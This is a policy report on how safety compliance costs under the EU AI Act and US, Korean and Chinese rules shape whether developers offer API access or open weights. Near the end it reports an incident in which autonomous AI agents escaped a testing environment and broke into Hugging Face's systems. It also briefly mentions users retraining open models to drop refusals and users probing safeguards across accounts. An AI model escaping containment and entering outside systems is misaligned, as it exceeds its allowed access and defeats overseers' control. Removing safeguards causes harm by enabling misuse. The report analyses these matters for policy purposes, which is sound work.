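# How safety compliance costs affect whether AI developers offer API access or open weights

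## What are the choices for releasing a model, and what does safety compliance involve?

A company that has trained a large AI model must decide how other people will get access to it. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights (or parameters), that a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell the answers, or publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run the model themselves. There are also several options in between. The choice determines who can monitor how people use the model and who can fix it when something goes wrong.

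Governments have begun to impose safety duties on developers of such models. The EU's AI Act does so for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Complying costs developers money through staff, testing, delay and legal risk, and the amount depends on how they release the model. Safety rules could therefore change how developers release their models, which would affect how much regulators and outsiders can see and control.

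### Five forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places release options on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open, and describes a tension along it between concentrating power and mitigating risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped write, uses a similar scale. When considering costs, it helps to divide the scale by who runs the model and under what licence, which gives five forms of release.

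| Form of release | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who can change or withdraw the model | Who earns the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated product | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer, within limits that the contract sets | Developer | Developer, from usage fees |
| Access through a host | Host | Host | Host, and the developer where a contract allows | Host, often with a share for the developer |
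| Open weights, restrictive licence | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, for that copy only | Whoever sells access, with payment to the developer where the licence requires it |
| Open weights, free licence | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, for that copy only | Whoever sells access; the developer only through its own services |

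An integrated product, such as a chatbot app, gives the developer the most control because the developer supplies both the model and the interface. The developer can filter an answer before the user reads it, or quickly replace the model.

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. The customer builds its own product on the API, so the developer may see the traffic without knowing who the end users are. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's examples. The customer can then use the altered model but doesn't receive its weights.

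How much the developer sees through its API depends partly on the contract. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include prompts and responses. Approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs under zero data retention, in which automated checks examine each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, such as when a person probes the safeguards repeatedly or spreads the work over many accounts. Anthropic dealt with this problem by requiring 30 days' retention from business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI was instead testing a system that automatically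 searches related interactions and shows its staff only the category and severity of an alert.

A host is a company other than the developer that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through Bedrock, which runs closed models in accounts that their developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic makes this review a condition of access but does not receive the content. Customers who have set Bedrock to retain nothing get an error when they call these models, unless AWS has approved an exception. AWS stores nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8. A developer can therefore already set a safety condition and transfer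 the monitoring work to a host by contract, without a statute.

Hosts serve open-weight models too, and whether they need the developer's permission depends on the licence. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The licence in its *Kimi-K3* lets anyone use, modify and resell the model free of charge, with two conditions for large businesses. A company that sells others access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to purely internal use or to access through Moonshot's own products and certified partners. The licence also disclaims liability for the model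 and its output.

The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Hosts of earlier Kimi models could download the weights and sell access without any deal. The new contracts bring Moonshot revenue, but they are also easier for the US government to block. A sanctions listing, for example, would clearly cover a hosting contract. According to Interconnected, former Biden administration official Peter Harrell thinks it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban a company from using weights it had merely downloaded, because the download might count as an exempt transfer of information.

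A free licence has no such conditions. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use as long as the copyright notice stays attached. GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models on one widely used index through June 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to the common term "open source" because most developers of such models withhold the training data and training code.

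Under either kind of licence, the developer can no longer withdraw the model once it is released. Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which hinders casual users, but anyone with a copy can keep running it or post it elsewhere. Users can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can sue a company that breaches the licence, but has no technical way to turn off that company's copy.

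Developers often combine these forms. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, through its apps and API before it published the weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Not everyone can run a model whose weights are published. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download and needs considerable computing power, so many users will use it through a company that hosts it.

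Developers often choose how to release a model for commercial reasons. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, and Interconnected reports that this is why the company opened its later models. Moonshot also has too few servers to meet demand, so it needs other companies to host its models. Alibaba instead tried keeping the most advanced version of Qwen exclusive to its own cloud. Interconnected doesn't attribute any of these decisions to safety rules, so not every change in how models are released should be read as a response to regulation.

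### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models are months behind closed ones. The form of release would matter much less for safety if they were years behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a composite index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached 337 about 93 days earlier. For the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, the lag was 177 days.

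This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The method also leaves out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the true lag is probably longer.

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones does not seem to be closing steadily. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to the summaries in its *Open-weight models*. On cybersecurity tasks, it found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier estimated four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems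 can act before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards.

### The parts of compliance and their costs

Safety compliance has six main parts, and the form of release affects most of them.

Evaluation before release means systematically testing what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with cyberattacks, and where it fails. Open-weight models need extra tests because malicious users can retrain them. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models in 2025 by fine-tuning them for harm, and reported that the results stayed below its threshold for high capability.

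Documentation includes technical records for regulators, instructions for companies that build on the model, and the model card, a public description of the model's purpose, performance and safety features. Copyright and training-data disclosure is a separate task that requires a policy for respecting copyright and a public summary of the training data. The AI Act requires both even from developers of open models that are exempt from other paperwork.

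Monitoring after release means tracking how the model performs and how people use it, and acting on the findings. A company that runs the model itself can log requests, filter answers and close accounts. A developer whose weights run on other people's machines can learn little beyond what appears in public reports and in modified versions that people post. Researchers have tried marking the weights so that copies can be traced, but making the marks survive modification remains an open problem. Incident reporting, which means recording and sharing cases of failure or misuse, is also harder with open weights, since a developer can report only the incidents it learns about.

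Security is a larger burden for developers of closed models. They have to protect their weights from thieves, possibly including states, for as long as the weights stay private, whereas developers who publish their weights need to guard them only until release. Bengio and colleagues judge that closing the current security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and that securing hardware supply chains would probably take years.

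Compliance costs fall into three types. One-off costs arise once for each model and cover the main round of tests, the first set of documents, the training-data summary and building a logging system. Recurring costs last as long as the developer offers the model and include reviewers, log storage, security staff, incident investigations and new tests after each update. Liability costs depend on events that may never happen, such as a fine or a damages claim. A developer can estimate them only by multiplying the probability of each event by the amount it would owe. In the meantime, it pays for lawyers and perhaps insurance.

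Publishing weights spares a developer much of the recurring cost, because it doesn't have to monitor copies that run on other people's servers. But its liability is harder to limit, because it cannot withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A disclaimer like Moonshot's may limit claims from people who accepted the licence, but it would not ordinarily bind a regulator or an injured third party. A developer that offers an API keeps paying the recurring cost, but it can limit the damage by correcting the model for every user at once. Some of the work that an open-weight developer avoids passes to the organisations that use its model. ComplexDiscovery points out that an organisation running its own copy takes on patching, monitoring and incident response.

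A rule changes a developer's choice between two forms of release only if it raises the cost of one more than the other, and by enough to outweigh the difference in what they earn. A test that costs the same under every form doesn't change which form the developer prefers. It might still lead a developer that gives its weights away and earns little from them to release nothing.

### Oversight as four abilities

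Oversight here means what regulators and outsiders can do about a model, and it consists of four abilities.

Seeing use means being able to learn what people do with the model. Logs make this possible, but they belong to the developer or the host. Regulators can see use only if the law requires these companies to report it or lets officials demand records. Academic researchers usually depend on what the companies choose to publish.

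Publishing a model's weights makes independent testing much easier, because anyone with the hardware can study the model's internals, retrain it or look for flaws without asking permission. Outsiders using an API can test only the behaviour that the developer exposes, on the developer's terms.

Stopping harm requires being able to cut off a dangerous user or take a dangerous model out of service. A regulator can order a developer or host to do this on its own servers, but with open weights the regulator would have to find each operator separately.

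Correcting a model means repairing a fault wherever people use the model. The company running a closed model can give everyone the repaired version. The developer of an open model can publish a repaired version but cannot make users adopt it, although a capable user can repair their own copy without waiting for the developer.

If a developer stops publishing weights and sells API access instead, a regulator can more easily have the model stopped or corrected, but independent researchers lose much of their ability to test it.

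### Three suspected shifts

According to the closure hypothesis, compliance costs lead developers to stop publishing weights and offer only products and APIs, probably because they could be liable for a model they cannot recall. The hypothesis would be more credible if developers that used to publish weights stopped soon after the duties took effect, especially for the models with the heaviest duties, while comparable developers not covered by the law kept publishing them. Company documents that give compliance as the reason would also support it, but public statements are somewhat suspect because a firm that closes a model to earn more from it may blame regulation. Exemptions for open models could instead encourage developers to publish weights.

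Under the withholding hypothesis, developers keep publishing weights but deny them to regulated markets. They would usually do this through a territorial exclusion, a licence term that refuses rights to people and companies in a named place. The best evidence would be a licence that excludes only the EU, with AI safety duties given as the reason rather than privacy or competition law. The evidence would be stronger if the developer still sold the same model in Europe through its own API, because that would indicate that the difficulty was in publishing the weights there. An exclusion may affect who is legally allowed to use the weights more than who can get them, because a file published in one country is easy to copy to another.

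According to the host hypothesis, developers and users leave compliance to hosting companies, which can spread the cost of monitoring and paperwork over many models and customers. The hypothesis would be supported by contracts that assign specific legal duties to the host, or by customers in regulated markets moving to hosts faster than similar customers elsewhere. A general rise in hosted use would be weak evidence, because most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 will use a host whatever the law requires.

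## What does the law ask of each form of release?

The EU's AI Act requires less of developers who give their models away than of those who sell access, but only for less capable models. Developers of the most capable models have the same legal duties whether they publish the weights or keep them on their own servers. California, New York and South Korea make little distinction between forms of release, however capable the model. A Chinese draft on exports favours API access.

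### Who has to comply in the EU

The AI Act's rules for models bind the provider, which is the company or other body that places a model on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets such terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

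A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure because it is typical for a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The rules therefore cover many developers besides the leading laboratories. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the rules if it does only one thing well, such as transcribing speech.

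"Placing on the market" means first supplying the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or for free. According to the European Commission, a developer does this when it first offers the model there through an API or uploads the weights to a public repository for download. Supplying the model through a cloud service, copying it onto a customer's own servers, or building it into a chatbot or phone app also counts.

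A developer can't avoid the duties by charging nothing or by using someone else's website. If company A uploads its model to a repository that company C runs, A is the provider, wherever A is based. A different company can become the provider, for instance after very heavy retraining or where the developer has clearly excluded the EU.

### The duties one by one

In its current form, the European Commission's *Article 53* gives providers four main duties. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting copyright holders who have opted out of having their work used for training.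 And they must publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it places a model on the market. Article 55, whose text is reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, applies only to systemic-risk models. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

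| Duty | API model without systemic risk | Open model that qualifies for the exemption | Open-weight model that fails the exemption | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities (Article 53) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
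| Public summary of training content (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere (Article 54) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission (Article 52) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing (Article 55) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks (Article 55) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents (Article 55) | No | No | No | Yes |
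| Cybersecurity for model and infrastructure (Article 55) | No | No | No | Yes |

A developer whose open-weight model doesn't qualify for the exemption has the same duties as one that sells a model through an API. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, give up most control over what people do with the model, and not charge for it.

### What qualifies as open source

The open-source exemption has three conditions. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer must publish the weights, a description of the architecture, and information on usage, including the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means for building it into a product. The developer must also not monetise the model, and the Commission interprets monetisation broadly. The table gives examples from the Commission's guidelines.

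| Arrangement | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer or share modified versions on the same terms | Yes |
| The developer verifies users for security, without unfair discrimination such as by country of origin | Yes |
| The licence bans specific uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, in a proportionate way | Yes |
| The developer sells optional support or a premium version, while the model itself stays free | Yes |
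| The licence allows only research or other non-commercial use | No |
| Companies above a certain number of users need an additional licence | No |
| Academic use is free but commercial use is not | No |
| Users must buy support, training or maintenance to get access | No |
| The model is available only on the developer's own site, which charges users or shows them paid advertisements | No |
| Users must hand over personal data for purposes other than the model's security | No |

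Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail because it requires larger hosts to enter an agreement much like the separate commercial licences that the Commission rules out. The MIT licence on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 should pass.

A developer can keep the exemption while selling API access to the same model, so long as the weights remain free for everyone else, but it loses the exemption if it charges hosts for the right to serve the model. For models below the systemic-risk threshold, this rule discourages deals like those Moonshot now seeks with hosts and leaves a developer's own API as one of the few ways to earn money from an exempt model.

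How much the exemption is worth is another matter. It removes two sets of documents and the EU representative. According to the European Commission, the documentation for authorities covers the architecture, the training process and data, the computing resources and the energy consumption. An exempt developer has to publish some of this anyway, because the architecture and usage information are conditions of the exemption. The copyright policy and the training summary remain because, as the Commission reasons in its guidelines, published weights reveal little about the training data or about compliance with copyright law. The law firm Slaughter and May reaches the same division of duties in Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*

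A developer that already writes good model cards may therefore save only a modest amount of paperwork. Not having to appoint a representative could matter more to a small group outside the EU, which would otherwise need to find and pay someone there before releasing a model.

### Where the exemption ends

None of this relief applies once a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The strongest open models are likely at or above this scale.

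A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties still apply while the Commission decides.

The European Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have already removed the risk. A developer that filters every answer on its own servers is still responsible for a systemic-risk model, just as an open developer is. But a provider may try to show that its model is less capable than "the most advanced models", a standard the Commission expects to rise over time. Open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so their developers might have a better chance with this argument. Still, the Commission may not accept that a three-month lag puts a model outside the leading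 group.

Developers may also be able to avoid the threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's total need not include the operations used to train the larger one, but it does include those used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible. A developer could conceivably keep a large model behind an API and publish a distilled version that stays below 10^25 operations and qualifies for the exemption. The legal position is not entirely clear, because the guidelines also treat later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the Commission accepted such a split, compliance costs would encourage developers to publish small models and sell access to large ones.

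In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Commission's Code of Practice wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. They thought the threshold for those duties had perhaps been appropriate when the Act passed but might soon become outdated. The Commission says in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* that the threshold is under review. Raising it would return some open models to the exemption. If it stays the same, more open models will lose the exemption as training runs grow.

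### The Code of Practice

Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, while its safety and security chapter concerns only systemic-risk models. A provider may comply in other ways, but it must then explain why they are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code measure by measure. It can also expect more requests from the AI Office for information and access to its models.

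According to the law firm Kennedys, signatories under the safety chapter adopt a framework for managing systemic risk across all their models and complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. They also report on the model and their risk work to the AI Office. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) extends the assessment, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee, to the surrounding system, other software that may contain the model, and the computing power available when people use it. A company with a single chatbot knows most of these things, but a company that publishes weights has to consider what other people might build with them.

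The chapter eases its security requirements for open models. Signatories have to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish or securely delete them. A model is also exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

Because of this second exemption, a company that publishes the weights of a strong model can lower costs for developers of closed models as well as for itself. On the index that Raschka used, no publicly available closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before about September 2026. If that index were an adequate measure of capability, every closed model released before then would now be exempt from the security commitment. The saving could be considerable, since Bengio and colleagues concluded that strong protection of weights requires a large investment.

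Publication doesn't end the other systemic-risk duties. Providers must assess and reduce risk throughout a model's life, including while people use it, and they must report serious incidents. The Act includes no instructions for doing this with copies the developer can't monitor. A developer that releases open weights has to rely mainly on tests and safeguards from before the release, which makes it harder to prove that it has done enough.

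### Enforcement and fines

The duties for new models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce risks, and have the model recalled from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing a request for information even without any other breach, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

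The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Any provider with a lower turnover faces the same €15 million maximum, even if it earns almost nothing from its model. The Commission has to consider each case and may well fine a small open developer far less, or not at all. But a cautious lawyer at such a company would still see a possible fine unrelated to the model's revenue.

In July 2026, the European Commission adopted detailed rules for these proceedings in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Under these rules, officials evaluating a model can ask for API access, the source code, the weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can require the provider to switch off logging so that it doesn't see what they test. For an open model, they could download the weights without asking, although they might still need the provider's help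 to examine how it trained the model.

The same regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding of a breach. Nobody can recall published weights, so such an order would be fully effective against an open model only if it came before the release. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has a particular reason to settle any doubts with the AI Office in advance, which could delay the release.

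### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus is a set of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendments do not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, although some headlines described a delay to the whole Act. In the chapter on those models, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes only a paragraph on how the Commission monitors codes of practice. The open-source exemption, the 10^25 threshold, the systemic-risk duties and the fines for model providers are unchanged.

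Three other parts of the Omnibus do affect the choice of release, mostly at the edges.

If the same company, or group of companies, develops both the model and the application, the AI Office alone now supervises the application, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and products already subject to EU safety law. A business that builds its application on someone else's API or open weights usually answers to national authorities instead. This gives a small advantage to companies that develop both, because their supervision is simpler.

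The amended Article 25 requires companies that supply parts for high-risk AI systems to agree in writing with the system's developer on what information, technical access and other help they will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models, and the Omnibus makes breaches punishable by fines. It is hard to see how the developer of an open-weight model could sign an agreement with every company that downloads its weights and puts them in a recruitment tool. The duty will apply along with the other high-risk rules from December 2027, and the Commission may clarify it before then.

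The EU's new ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material requires more of companies that can do more about misuse, unlike its uniform approach to systemic-risk models. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. Systems that could foreseeably produce such material need reasonable safeguards, and their providers must correct misuse that they observe or that others report. According to the recitals (the explanatory part of the law), what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, for example through an open-source release. Providers that keep control through a website or platform may also need ways to track and report misuse.

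### Rules outside the EU

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

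The law defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so it covers both API access and open weights. The form of release matters mainly for security, because the framework has to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights. The $500 million revenue limit may indirectly help companies that give their models away, since they could stay below it for longer than companies that sell access.

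New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it close to California's law. The Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a much shorter deadline than California's. The Act does not set lighter duties for open weights.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026, although the government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The act's safety duties depend on the computing power used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Unlike the EU's law, it has no general exemption for open models. Companies that offer generative AI products or services must also tell users that they are dealing with AI. With open weights, this duty will often fall to a host or an application developer because they offer the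 service.

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The list is not final, but in the meantime exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

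If the draft took effect in this form, a Chinese developer of a restricted model could sell API access to foreign customers without an export licence, but would need one before a foreign host could run the model. Publishing new weights would also require some paperwork. Chinese companies make the best open models, so even a light licensing step could affect what the rest of the world can download. The ministry says that preventing misuse is one of its aims, but these trade controls have little to do with the EU's testing and reporting duties. If Chinese developers start keeping more of their models closed, it will be difficult to tell whether the EU's rules or China's export controls were the reason.

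## How much does compliance cost, and who can bear it?

There is no reliable figure for what developers spend to comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, or with the laws of California and New York. The few estimates cover mostly testing and paperwork, and they range from a few hundred hours of staff time to about €1.4 million per model, which is very little for a leading laboratory. Monitoring an API and protecting weights from theft probably cost more, though nobody seems to have published a price for either, and delay may cost more still.

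### The EU's early figures

The most quoted figures are for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, rather than for the models that developers offer through an API or as open weights. Researchers estimated the costs for high-risk systems when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to *AIReg-Bench* (2025), their estimates included €7,500 to assess one system and up to 17% of a project's total cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats a figure of up to €400,000 for bringing a system into compliance. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office in 2024 put the compliance cost for a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards.

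The figures differ so much partly because some cover a single assessment and others cover all compliance work. None of them covers the duties of a company that trains a general-purpose model, and there appears to be no official estimate of what those duties cost. The Code of Practice gives no figure, saying only that dealing with systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

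### An estimate for general-purpose models

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for such models is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. The estimate is for the European Parliament's draft Article 28b, which was tougher than the other proposals then under negotiation but never became law.

For internal evaluation, the memo assumes five extra full-time staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries, with the work taking a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute. For external evaluation, it assumes independent experts who charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month for one to three months. It also allows for failed evaluations that the developer has to repeat. It assumes that documentation and quality management cost the same for every model.

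| Training operations | Assumed investment in the model | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

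The Future Society calls these costs negligible. Some of its assumptions, such as the salaries, raise the estimate, but others may understate the burden.

The percentages depend heavily on the investment figure, which includes the full price of the chips even though the developer can reuse them for later models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If the true figure were €50 million, the same compliance work would cost about 2% of that instead of 0.42%.

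The €360,000 for documentation and quality management, over 40% of the total for the smallest model, comes from the Commission's 2021 assessment of high-risk systems. The memo also leaves out the cost of monitoring use, handling incidents and protecting weights. The percentages are therefore best read as rough estimates of the cost of testing and paperwork.

### American estimates

California's official analysis of SB 53 does not estimate developers' compliance costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) counted only what the state would spend, including about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants at the Department of Justice. The version of the bill it analyzed still included annual audits from 2030, a requirement the legislature later removed.

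*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart, who opposed the bill, got these numbers by asking several language models to read it and estimate the work. The version they read required regular third-party audits and predated the amendments that brought the bill closer to California's law. The method is weak, and the models' estimates varied widely.

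The closest thing to an official compliance estimate for frontier developers comes from a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. According to AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), the department expected the quarterly reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if the rule covered 15 companies, the most it thought the rule would cover. Industry groups replied that this was far too low. The same article includes first-year estimates generated by three language models, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours.

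Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record in general. AEI cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one estimate as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

Although Rinehart and The Future Society had opposite aims, both estimated costs that a leading laboratory could easily afford. Rinehart's highest first-year estimate comes to roughly $283,000 at about $100 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, so this is less than 0.3% of the training cost.

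### What evaluators charge

Outside evaluation can cost much more than these estimates assume. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of audit and gives rough prices for them, "with very high uncertainty".

| Level of audit | What the auditor does | Rough price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the company's statements largely at face value and tests for several weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 |
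| 2 | Gathers its own evidence over several months and checks that the tested model is the one in use | $1 million or more |
| 3 and 4 | Has continuous access and looks for deliberate concealment | Several million dollars a year |

The paper advocates audits, so there is no obvious reason for it to exaggerate their price. It recommends the first level of audit for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. It describes the third as very difficult today and the fourth as infeasible.

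Some companies plan to spend far more than this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share averages about $200 million a year. Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. But the spending is voluntary and covers much more than the tests for a single model, so it is a poor guide to the cost of obeying the law. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

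The compliance cost that matters for a developer's choice is the added cost, meaning what it would not have spent without the law. A company that already runs dangerous-capability tests and publishes long model cards may need to add little beyond legal review and forms. For a company that does neither, almost the entire compliance programme is an added cost. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compares a draft of the Code with what over a dozen leading companies were already doing or had committed to do. Nobody has used such a comparison to estimate the added cost in euros.

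### The running costs of an API

Basic capability tests, the copyright policy and the training-data summary cost much the same for every release because they don't depend on who will run the model. An API adds the recurring costs of monitoring and incident handling.

More traffic means more logs to store and more alerts to review, although automation keeps the cost from rising as fast as traffic. No reliable public figure exists for what this work costs. It would also be hard to separate out the spending due to safety law, since a company that sells API access needs to detect fraud and stolen accounts anyway.

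Updates raise compliance costs because each significant change can make earlier test results out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends continuous automated monitoring of an API's behaviour, but only yearly or half-yearly reviews of slower-changing matters such as a company's governance.

Under the Code of Practice, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. A company can't easily meet a two-day deadline without staff on call, and it would have to pay them even if no incident ever occurred, so the cost of incident handling is largely fixed.

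*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigation took only 18 person-days, but the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. The figure also excludes any work by OpenAI's own staff. California's law did not require a report, because the incident fell outside its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. A serious incident can therefore create a lot of work for a company that isn't legally required.

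### Testing open weights before release

Releasing a model's weights shifts much of the compliance cost to testing before release, which matters more because the release can't be undone, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out.

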